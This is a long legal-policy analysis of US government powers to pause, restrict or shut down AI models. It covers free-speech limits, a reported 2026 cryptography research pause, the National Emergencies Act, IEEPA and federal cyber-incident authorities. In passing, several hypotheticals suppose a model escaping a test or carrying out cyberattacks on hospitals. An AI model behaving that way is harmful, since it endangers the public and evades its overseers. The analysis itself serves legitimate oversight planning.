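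It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce, as they would protect text produced with any other tool, but not to treat the model as a speaker with rights of its own. The First Amendment also protects readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it, even though the foreign authors had no obvious First Amendment rights. But the law professor Peter Salib argues that a model's outputs are not protected speech because no person is communicating through them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

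The government can restrict some of a model's answers even if they are speech. Mark and Scher think a rule against instructions for making biological weapons would have to pass the strictest test, which requires a compelling purpose and no more restriction of speech than necessary. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack. The case helps justify restrictions aimed at harms that are still speculative, but the law in that case covered help given to particular groups, and a released model is available to everyone.

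In case 2, the president might order a company to take a model offline until officials approved its return. If access to the model counts as speech, this would work like a licensing system, which courts allow only if officials have clear standards and decide promptly, a judge can review the decision, and the government has to justify a refusal. A secret order with no stated standard would lack all of these safeguards. In case 1, the company has a much weaker free speech argument against an order to switch off its chips, because the government would be regulating machinery rather than publication.

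### The cryptography pause of late 2026

In late 2026 the government got AI companies to hold back research, apparently by asking them. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

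VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did. A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said all three had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Anthropic still released separate findings on lattice cryptography, a family of newer encryption methods, on November 30.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said they had promptly reported them to the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings, were not publishing their methods, and were adding safeguards so that their models, including those used internally, would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement does not mention a pause.

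The companies also cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, because defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. She has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is good. A pause does reduce the risk that spies will steal an attack, but it also leaves defenders unaware of weaknesses that another country may discover.

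No one has publicly identified a legal power behind the request. The joint statement describes consultation with the government, not an order. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the companies should act responsibly, as they had committed to do in the White House Accord. He did not cite a statute. The secrecy laws would not have helped much, because the findings are not nuclear, nobody can patent a purely mathematical weakness, and the companies found the weaknesses in their own models' work.

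A company can legally refuse a request, but it may hesitate if the same government can delay its products. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that informal pressure on booksellers could be a prior restraint, and in 2024 it unanimously reaffirmed that officials may not use threats to suppress speech. A company that could prove such a threat would have a case. None has alleged one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said publicly that the government was right to make these decisions.

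The NSA is now considering stricter rules, Geo News reports. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The agency tried a milder approach after the fight over the 1978 secrecy orders. A committee of academics and NSA representatives recommended that cryptographers send their papers to the agency before publishing, and many did so voluntarily.

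Clearances would give the government more control over researchers, who would probably have to sign secrecy agreements like the one in *Snepp*. Clearances would also exclude many of the foreign experts whom American AI companies employ. One of the Reuters sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. One source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap holds for cryptography, a pause of much more than three months could let a Chinese laboratory find the same weaknesses before the Americans resume work.

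## The National Emergencies Act of 1976 and the checks on a declaration

Many emergency powers, including the radio power in the Communications Act, are available only after a president declares a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act (NEA) sets out how a president declares one and how Congress can end it. A president can complete a declaration in an afternoon, but since 1985 Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses to end an emergency. Few of the powers that a declaration makes available would stop a dangerous AI system.

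### Why Congress passed the act

In the early 1970s, a special Senate committee studied what would happen if the government ended the national emergency that Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. The committee found that four national emergencies were in force, though senators had believed Truman's was the only one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The other three dated from the banking crisis of 1933, a postal strike in 1970 and a currency and trade crisis in 1971. The committee also listed about 470 legal provisions that gave the executive branch special powers in an emergency.

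President Gerald Ford signed the NEA on September 14, 1976. It set rules for new declarations and, after a two-year delay, ended the powers that rested on the old ones.

### From the declaration to the first anniversary

The NEA does not define an emergency. The president declares one, immediately sends the declaration to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

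Under the act's text, in OpenJurist's *TITLE 50*, officials also cannot use an emergency power until the president names the statute that grants it, either in the declaration or in a later published order. An AI company would then at least know which law to challenge. If the government's June 2026 order to Anthropic had relied on a declared emergency, the government could not have withheld the order's legal basis.

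After that, the president's duties are light. He or she sends Congress the significant orders issued under the emergency and reports every six months on what the government has spent because of it. Switching off a model costs the government very little, so Congress would learn almost nothing from a spending report about whether the shutdown was still justified.

Every six months, each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. In practice, Congress treats this as optional. A Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such review until 2005.

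An emergency expires on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before. Presidents have renewed the Iran emergency of November 1979 every year since. Nobody enforces the deadlines closely. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* notes that a second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late. The government still treats it as in force. The law professor Elena Chachko, in Notice & Comment's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, counted 54 active emergencies in 2026, up from 30 in 2013.

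### What a declaration makes available

The NEA itself grants no emergency powers. A president's declaration makes available powers in other statutes, and Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 such provisions. Chachko's figure of roughly 150 probably includes a few that require a declaration by Congress.

Most of the powers that a declaration unlocks have nothing to do with AI. Of those that do, IEEPA is the most useful, and most declarations rely on it. The president could use the radio power to shut down cell towers but not a data center's cables. The patent office can keep secrecy orders in force for as long as an emergency lasts. The Pentagon can call up as many as a million reservists, some of whom know how to repair computer networks, for up to two years. The government could also use a military construction power to fund a secure data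 center, though not quickly.

A declaration also lets the president waive some limits on Defense Production Act subsidies. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) reports that Trump used his national energy emergency to gain this power. A future president could use it to pay for defenses against AI-driven attacks.

None of these powers lets a president order an American company to halt a training run that involves no foreigners. Orders that come closer, such as a DPA allocation of chips or a license requirement for exporting weights, don't currently require a declaration.

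### How the Supreme Court took away Congress's veto

Under the original NEA, Congress could end an emergency with a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both houses but not the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a similar provision in immigration law, which the House of Representatives had used to overrule the attorney general's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president.

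In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution in the NEA with a joint resolution, which a president can veto. Under the old rule, a bare majority in each house could end an emergency. Now a president can keep one going with the support of 34 senators. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, wrongly argued that it would make little practical difference because a disagreement between Congress and the president would end in an impasse either way.

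The NEA speeds up the vote on a resolution to end an emergency and bars Senate filibusters. A committee has 15 days to report the resolution, and the full chamber has three more days to vote on it. The other chamber then has the same 18 days. Even if Congress met every deadline, the process could take 36 days, and the president would then have about ten days to sign or veto the resolution. An order that took a model offline for a month could expire before Congress finished voting on whether to end the emergency.

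### The border wall and the tariffs

In February 2019, after Congress refused him the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, Trump declared a national emergency and took the money from the military construction budget. "I didn't need to do this," he said, explaining that he wanted to build the wall faster. Goitein considers this a break with a tradition of restraint, because earlier presidents had mostly kept such powers for events that at least arguably required immediate action.

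The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed, 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress passed a second resolution that September, and Trump vetoed it too. The Senate fell seven votes short of overriding that veto.

Members of Congress had introduced 16 of these resolutions by February 2025, and only one had become law. President Biden signed it in 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency.

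The same thing happened with the tariff emergencies. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end Trump's emergency over Canada, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In October it voted 52 to 48 to end another over Brazil, according to News From The States. The next day it voted again to end the Canada emergency, 50 to 46. But the House was not voting on these resolutions. Its Republican leaders had passed a rule under which the remaining days of the 2025 session did not count as calendar days, so the committee's 15-day deadline never arrived. Democrats had also used rules to turn off the fast-track procedure, in 2019 and 2021.

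The House finally voted on the Canada emergency on February 11, 2026, after some Republicans rebelled against their leaders. Fortune (2026) reported that the resolution passed 219 to 211, with six Republicans in favor. That was far short of the majority needed to override a veto. Later that month, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in *Learning Resources* without deciding whether there had been an emergency.

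### Whether a court will decide that there is no emergency

Judges rarely answer that question. Diamond explains that they often treat it as a political question, meaning one the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington rejected a challenge to the border emergency on that ground.

Some statutes set conditions beyond the declaration itself, which gives a court more to review. IEEPA, for example, requires an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat. Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped bring the case against the tariffs, told The UnPopulist that the federal trade court had largely agreed that judges can review whether such a threat exists. But by Diamond's count, nearly 100 of the provisions require only the declaration.

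A company fighting an AI order would therefore do better to argue that the statute does not authorize the order than to dispute the emergency. Courts have become more receptive to such arguments, which Chachko attributes to presidents who declared emergencies over ordinary policy disputes and to domestic companies that can afford to sue. She proposes that when a president uses a broad emergency statute in a new way, courts should presume that it does not override a narrower law on the same subject. This presumption would work against a president who used IEEPA to avoid the limits in export-control law. It might help a president responding to an accident inside an American AI laboratory, because Congress has passed no specific law on such accidents.

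Diamond wants courts to examine the facts more closely when an administration has a record of dubious emergencies. His main example is the energy emergency, which Trump declared on his first day back in office because the country supposedly produced too little energy, while his administration was trying to block new wind farms. Under Diamond's approach, a judge might hold an evidentiary hearing and let the challengers demand documents. A declaration backed by test logs showing that a model had broken into a hospital's network could survive that scrutiny, but one based on a secret assessment that the president refused to show the judge might not. If presidents overuse the power to declare emergencies, judges may no longer take a declaration on trust when there is a real AI emergency.

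### Draft orders kept ready to sign

Presidential emergency action documents are classified draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that administrations keep for use in a catastrophe. Eisenhower's officials began writing them in the 1950s in case of nuclear war, and later administrations have revised them.

The government has never released a presidential emergency action document, which is drafted in advance for a president to sign in a crisis. Outsiders know about these documents only from budget requests, old memos and other records. Some early drafts covered censorship and the detention of people considered dangerous. Records from George W. Bush's presidential library, released in 2022, show that his administration was reviewing at least one draft based on section 706 of the Communications Act. A president may therefore already have an order for closing communications facilities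 ready to sign. Nobody outside the government knows whether any of the drafts deal with AI.

Drafting an AI order in advance could save hours in a crisis, and it would give government lawyers time to find the order's weak points. The draft cannot give a president any power that the law does not. The drawback is that members of Congress and outside lawyers would not have seen it.

### Bills to end an emergency after 30 days

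The main reform proposals would reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to keep it. The Niskanen Center describes two such bills, the House's ARTICLE ONE Act and the Senate's REPUBLIC Act, as amended in committee in 2024. Under both, an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it under fast-track rules. With approval it could last up to a year, and each renewal would need another vote. If Congress did not approve it, the president could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term.

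Neither bill became law. Representatives Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced the ARTICLE ONE Act on August 20, 2026. The bill would require Congress to approve both the declaration and the powers used under it, according to Cohen's office (*Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval*, 2026). No floor vote had been reported by December 5. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

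A 2019 Senate version had 18 Republican cosponsors but exempted emergencies under IEEPA. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) pointed out that this exempted all but three of the 34 emergencies then in force. A similar exemption would also exclude the declarations most likely to matter for AI.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. They can then hold hearings, stop the House from switching off the fast-track procedure, and pass resolutions ending emergencies by simple majority. Trump can still veto those resolutions and the reform bills. In *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, Anderson (2026) sees the same obstacle and no direct way to end the war, even after the Democrats' win. Congress's best chance may be to attach the 30-day limit to legislation the president needs, such as the annual defense bill.

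In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), Somin and the legal scholar Joshua Braver urged the new Congress to take this opportunity. They also want short deadlines, approval by Congress, and closer review by judges.

### An AI emergency that lasts four months

Suppose a foreign group steals the weights of an American frontier model and uses copies of the model to attack hospitals. On March 1, 2027, the president declares a national emergency, blocks the group's accounts with American cloud companies under IEEPA, and calls up reservists to help hospitals repair their systems. The repairs will take until July.

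Under current law, the emergency could continue until March 1, 2028, without a vote in either house. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act's 2024 terms, it would end on March 31 unless both houses approved it. One vote would cover the remaining three months. If the vote failed, the reservists could no longer serve under that declaration, although the president might have other ways to keep some of them. If the law exempted IEEPA, the president could keep the account blocks in place by putting them in a separate declaration.

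The ban on a second declaration would be harder to apply. In May, another group might obtain a copy of the same weights, or the first group might train its copy to attack power plants instead. The president would call either a new emergency, and opponents would reply that it involved the same stolen model. A court might have to decide what "the same circumstances" means while the attacks continued.

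After a visible disaster, even a divided Congress seems unlikely to let protections lapse in the middle of the crisis. Congress authorized military force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A lapse is a more serious worry when the president has acted early and nothing terrible has happened yet, because members would have to judge the danger from test results that many of them could not evaluate. A company under an emergency order would also have a reason to spend those 30 days lobbying against approval.

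The limit would not apply to powers that need no declaration, so it would not have affected the June order to Anthropic if that order rested on export-control law. It could apply to the DPA if Congress also passed H.R. 7688, which would place new conditions on the priority powers. A president could then divert a developer's chips for 30 days on a declaration alone, but would need Congress's approval to continue.

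If an emergency involved an open-weight model, the danger might last indefinitely, because people would keep their copies. Under the current NEA, presidents could renew the emergency for decades, as they have with Iran. Under the reform bills, Congress would have to vote on it every year, which would give members a reason to write an ordinary law instead.

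## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, from 1977 to the 2026 tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives presidents an express power to prohibit, which the Defense Production Act does not. Companies that disobey also risk much larger penalties. But Congress wrote IEEPA for dealings with foreigners. A president could use it to cut off a foreign customer or AI developer within hours, but it would be much harder to use against an American company training a model in the United States for its own use.

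### Three conditions, nine verbs and a foreign interest

IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents used that wartime law in peacetime between 1945 and the early 1970s to seize foreign assets, restrict exports and tax imports. Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to set new limits on such powers.

*International Emergency Economic Powers*, the act's text in the U.S. Code, sets three conditions. There must be an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The president must declare a national emergency over that threat. A new threat requires a new declaration, so an existing emergency over foreign hackers would not cover an accident at an American AI company.

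The president can then apply any of the act's nine verbs, from "investigate" to "prohibit", to almost any dealing in property, including holding, using, transferring, importing or exporting it. But this power covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

Some of the act's provisions would help in a crisis. The president can block the use of property during an investigation, before all the evidence is in. Officials can demand sworn reports about foreign interests and transactions, which might show who abroad is renting American chips. As under the Defense Production Act, a company that obeys an order in good faith is protected from lawsuits. But the president can take ownership of property only if the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked by foreigners, and only if the property belongs to a foreigner who was involved.

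A person who willfully violates an order faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Without proving willfulness, the government can also impose a civil penalty of up to a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. OFAC (2025), the Treasury office that runs sanctions, raised the fixed sum to $377,700 in January 2025. It stayed there in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented the release of the inflation figures needed to adjust it, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*. The transaction-based limit matters more for an AI company, because a cloud provider that carried out a forbidden $500 million contract could face a penalty of $1 billion.

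### The Berman Amendment and the 2020 app bans

IEEPA does not let a president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value or the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added the second exemption, the Berman Amendment, in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 Congress added CD-ROMs to the exemption's list of examples and extended it to any "format or medium of transmission".

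The best-known test of the amendment came in 2020, when President Trump tried to ban two Chinese apps, TikTok and WeChat. The Commerce Department ordered app stores to stop distributing TikTok and forbade American companies to host it. Officials stressed that they were regulating only transactions between businesses.

In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked the TikTok ban at the request of three users. Judge Wendy Beetlestone looked at the ban's effect, which would be to stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos and other material with people abroad. According to ASIL Insights (2021), she thought the government's argument about business transactions ignored the word "indirectly" in the Act.

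In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached the same result through different reasoning. Judge Carl Nichols asked what the government was trying to control. Officials had written that they wanted to keep Americans' data from reaching China and Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans. The "data" included text, images and video, so the ban was aimed at informational materials. Nichols suggested that the government might be able to shut down The New York Times for smuggling drugs with its newspapers, but could not do so to stop the flow of news.

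He also found that the department had probably acted arbitrarily, because it never considered waiting to see whether TikTok's Chinese owner would sell the app. An AI company could make a similar argument if officials took a model offline without considering whether the company could disable only the model's hacking abilities.

In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the WeChat ban because it raised serious First Amendment questions, since many Chinese-speaking Americans had no practical substitute for the app. The users also argued that the ban violated IEEPA's exemption for personal communications, but the judge was not persuaded that they were likely to win on that point. Chatbot users would have a weaker First Amendment argument of this kind if they could switch to a competitor's model.

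These rulings were all preliminary, and no appeals court reviewed them before President Biden revoked the bans in June 2021. Congress later passed a separate law to force TikTok's sale, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

### Are weights and answers "informational materials"?

Suppose a Chinese company's hosted model starts producing working cyberattacks, and the president forbids American companies to offer it. Under Nichols's approach, the government could say that the order was meant to stop hacking and that any loss of ordinary conversation was incidental. Under Beetlestone's approach, the company could reply that the order would stop millions of people from exchanging text with the model, and that this effect was not incidental. The government would have more trouble under both approaches if the danger were instructions for making a pathogen, because instructions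 are information.

A Treasury sanctions rule might help the government. It excludes from the exemption materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot's answer does not exist until someone asks a question. But Nichols rejected the rule as too broad, because it would allow such restrictions even when the government aimed to control information.

The weights of an open-weight model are a finished file, like the contents of a CD-ROM, so the Treasury rule would not help the government restrict them. The Institute for Law & AI considers it unsettled whether the exemption covers sending weights overseas. The government can argue, as it would in a free speech case, that weights are machinery. A company can answer that Congress protected information in any format and listed CD-ROMs, which people commonly used for software.

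There is an exception for some exports that other laws already control. A president might therefore put the weights under export controls first, but would then have little need for IEEPA. The exception does not apply to imports, so it would not help a president ban Americans from downloading a Chinese open-weight model.

### What the tariff ruling changed

In *Learning Resources*, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down tariffs of at least 10 percent, with some exceptions, on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods had reached 145 percent at one point. The government based its case on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the Act.

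Chief Justice Roberts gave several reasons why those words were not enough. The act never mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The same clause also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. And in half a century, no earlier president had used the act to impose tariffs.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that a tariff is a milder measure than the import bans the act plainly allows. Roberts replied that taxing is a different kind of power, even if it is less extreme. As a result, a president can't use IEEPA to put a 1 percent tariff on imported AI chips, but can probably still use it to ban them.

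The decision barely affects the act's ordinary uses. Roberts described the act's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An order forbidding an American company to sell model access to a named foreign group fits that description well. An order letting the company keep selling if it paid the government a share of the revenue would be much closer to the tariffs the Court rejected.

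A company fighting an AI order would also cite the major questions doctrine, but the doctrine had less support among the justices than Roberts's language suggests. Three of the six justices in the majority did not rely on it, and the three dissenters wanted an exception for foreign affairs. Six justices might therefore decline to apply the doctrine against a modest order aimed at foreigners. An order that halted all frontier training in the United States because the developers had some foreign shareholders would be far more vulnerable. It would be new and enormous, as the tariffs were, and its connection to the statute's text would be weak.

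The litigation also shows that the timing of court relief would be hard to predict. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their decisions, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Importers paid them for about a year. TikTok won its first injunction nine days after suing, a few hours before the app stores had to remove the app. An AI company would not have time to get an injunction first if the order took effect at once.

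### Foreign technology and foreign cloud customers

The TikTok and WeChat bans relied on Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019. The order declared an emergency over communications technology supplied by companies controlled by foreign adversaries. It prohibited transactions in such technology that create an undue risk of sabotage or an unacceptable risk to national security, and directed the commerce secretary to identify them.

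Presidents of both parties have renewed that emergency. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its authority under the order to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and in January 2025 it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Kaspersky left the American market, and no court decided whether its software was informational material.

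The order could be useful against a foreign developer with a hosted model. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could use IEEPA to make foreign companies meet safety and security requirements before selling AI services in the United States. The order would be much less useful for keeping foreigners from accessing an American model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay in Harvard Law Review, points out that officials designed the order for technology entering the country, and argues that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the June order to Anthropic than export-control law was.

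Foreigners who rent American computing power are a better target. In January 2021, the day before he left office, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules making cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Biden's 2023 AI order added a duty to report foreign customers whose transactions could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The legal basis was an emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad.

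In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required each provider to run a program to identify its foreign customers and to make sure that its foreign resellers did the same. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he left his own 2021 order in place. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, so a president still cannot count on providers knowing who their foreign customers are.

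Such records could save officials days. Suppose a criminal group in another country steals the weights of an American model and runs 50 copies on chips it rents from three American cloud companies. Both the threat and the interest in the rented accounts are foreign, so once the president has declared an emergency, Treasury can order the companies to close the accounts. There is some precedent, because American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, as the Harvard Law Review notes. But if the companies have never checked their customers' identities, officials first have to work out which accounts belong to the group. The order also wouldn't stop copies running on the group's own machines.

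### Limits on investment abroad

Presidents have also used IEEPA to restrict American investment in foreign AI developers. Biden declared an emergency over such investment in August 2023, and Treasury's rule took effect in January 2025. The rule bars Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems above a computing threshold, generally 10^25 operations, and requires them to report investments connected to some smaller systems. Violators face IEEPA's civil penalties, as the Treasury Department's *Inflation Adjustment to Maximum Civil Monetary Penalty* explains. In December 2025 Congress included limits on such investment in the annual defense law and told Treasury to write new rules. The existing rule remains in force in the meantime.

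These limits may slow a Chinese developer over several years by depriving it of money and expertise, but they would not help a president stop a training run already under way.

### An American developer with foreign investors, customers and suppliers

Almost every frontier AI company has a foreign connection. Anthropic's investors, for example, include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. A president might declare an emergency over foreign governments' attempts to steal model weights, cite the foreign shareholders, and order the company in case 1 to stop training.

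The government's best argument would be that "any interest" should be read literally. In 2002 a federal appeals court let Treasury freeze the assets of an Islamic charity in Illinois, although the charity was an American corporation. The court cared more about who might benefit from the money than about who had legal title to it. A foreign fund that owns shares in an AI company would benefit from the company's model.

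The company could reply that its shareholders own shares, not its servers or weights, a distinction the Supreme Court has long recognized. The charity was raising money to spend abroad, but the AI company would use its own machines at home. Foreigners also own shares in nearly every large American business, so the government's reading would let a president control most of the economy by declaring an emergency. The company has the better argument. A president could freeze the foreign fund's shares, which would stop the fund from selling or voting them, but the training run would continue.

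A foreign customer has a more direct interest because it has a contract for the service. The president could forbid the company to serve customers abroad, or require safety tests before it does, as the Institute for Law & AI suggests. There are no customers to cut off in case 1, but such an order could matter a great deal in case 2. If the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, it might have to withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June under a different law.

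A foreign chip supplier usually retains no interest in the chips once the developer has paid for them. The president could ban further imports, which would delay the next data center but would not remove chips already installed in the current one.

The financing gives the government a stronger argument. Suppose a Japanese bank has lent $10 billion for the data center and holds the chips as collateral. The bank has an interest in the chips themselves, so the act's text would arguably let the president prohibit their use. Paying off the loan early might not help the company, because the president could prohibit that payment too.

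Even then, the order would have to "deal with" the foreign threat in the declaration, and the bank's loan did not make the model dangerous. In 2025 the federal trade court struck down the drug-trafficking tariffs partly because they pressured other governments rather than addressing the trafficking. The Supreme Court did not decide that point, but a company would raise it. A freeze could also violate the Fourth Amendment. In 2012 the appeals court that covers California ruled that Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing an Oregon charity's assets. In a real emergency, a court might excuse a short delay in getting one.

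If the developer in case 1 has only American investors and lenders, owns its chips and lets only its American staff use the model, IEEPA probably does not cover the training run. The president could say that foreign spies were trying to steal the weights, which might make the threat partly foreign, but a spy who has not yet stolen the weights has no property interest in them. If the theft succeeded, the president could forbid American cloud companies to run the stolen copy, but the developer could keep training the original.

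## Federal powers in a cyberattack driven by AI

When an AI system attacks computers, the government usually has a crime to investigate, which may not be true when a dangerous model is in a laboratory. Judges can then authorize the FBI to seize servers and delete hostile software without anyone declaring an emergency. The executive branch also has a plan for coordinating its agencies and a small fund for helping victims, and it can use the military abroad. But it has no general power to order a private company to disconnect a machine, and the president cannot close the company's cables in peacetime, so the fastest steps depend on companies agreeing to take them.

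### Who does what under the 2016 directive

President Obama's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41, divided the federal response to cyberattacks among three agencies. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, investigates the attack and looks for ways to disrupt it. The Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect and repair their systems, a job that now belongs to its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gathers and analyzes intelligence about the threat.

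If an incident is likely to harm national security, the economy or public health, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which may include private companies. Any two agencies that regularly attend the White House's cyber policy meetings can request one. Obama's definition of a cyber incident covers any event on a network that endangers computers or data, even without a human attacker, so it would cover a model that escaped from a test by accident.

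The directive gives no agency any new legal power, and a company can decline to join the group.

No later president has announced a replacement for the directive, but the White House posts have changed. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) puts the president's cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", in charge of the group that sets policy during an incident. The first Trump administration abolished that post in 2018, and Congress created the job of national cyber director in 2021. The most recent director, Sean Cairncross, lost the job in November 2026. Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Cairncross left during a series of outages that had grounded flights nationwide and disrupted the NSA's classified network, though officials saw no sign of a coordinated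 cyberattack. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is to run the office until the Senate votes on a successor. Clayton also has AI duties, so he would hold three of the relevant jobs in an AI-driven attack.

### A small fund and an unfinished reporting rule

Congress provided some emergency money for cyberattacks in the 2021 infrastructure law. The secretary of homeland security can declare a significant incident, after consulting the national cyber director, if one has happened or is about to happen and the government's ordinary resources will probably not be enough. The declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it. CISA can then use the fund to send in experts, reimburse other agencies, and help public bodies and private companies replace damaged equipment.

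Congress gave the fund $100 million over five years. By comparison, the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, cost its parent company about $3 billion. The fund could pay for specialists in the first weeks of a large attack, but not for the recovery. The power to make a declaration does not let the secretary give orders to companies, and it expires in November 2028. No secretary appears to have made a declaration.

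Officials also need to know that an attack is happening. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), it was still there on November 10, and for now only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The government has not released the text, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

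The rule might still leave a gap for AI. CISA's 2024 proposal covered incidents on a company's own systems. A large hospital would have to report that an AI agent had broken in, but the agent's developer might not have to report anything if its own systems were unharmed. The 72-hour limit is also long when the attacker can operate continuously.

### Orders to agencies and orders to companies

CISA can issue emergency directives to federal civilian agencies about their own computers. A directive also covers systems that contractors run for an agency, but not military or intelligence systems. In December 2020, after Russian spies hid a back door in network software made by SolarWinds, CISA told agencies to disconnect the affected products immediately and confirm by noon the next day. Agencies don't always comply in full. An inspector general found that the government's cyber directives "lack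 teeth", according to news that appeared alongside Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

For a private company, the same directive is only advice. CISA can subpoena an internet provider to learn who owns a vulnerable device in critical infrastructure, but only to warn the owner. It can't make the owner fix the device.

Some industry regulators have more power. After ransomware shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to report attacks and strengthen their defenses, and it did not have to consult the public first. No regulator appears to have a comparable emergency power over cloud companies, which matter more in an attack by an AI agent because the agent needs computers to run on.

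### Warrants to delete software and seize servers

The government's main power over private machines comes from warrants issued by judges. Until December 2016, federal magistrate judges could usually approve searches only within their own district. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets them authorize remote access to computers outside it if the suspect has used technology to hide a computer's location, or if hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts.

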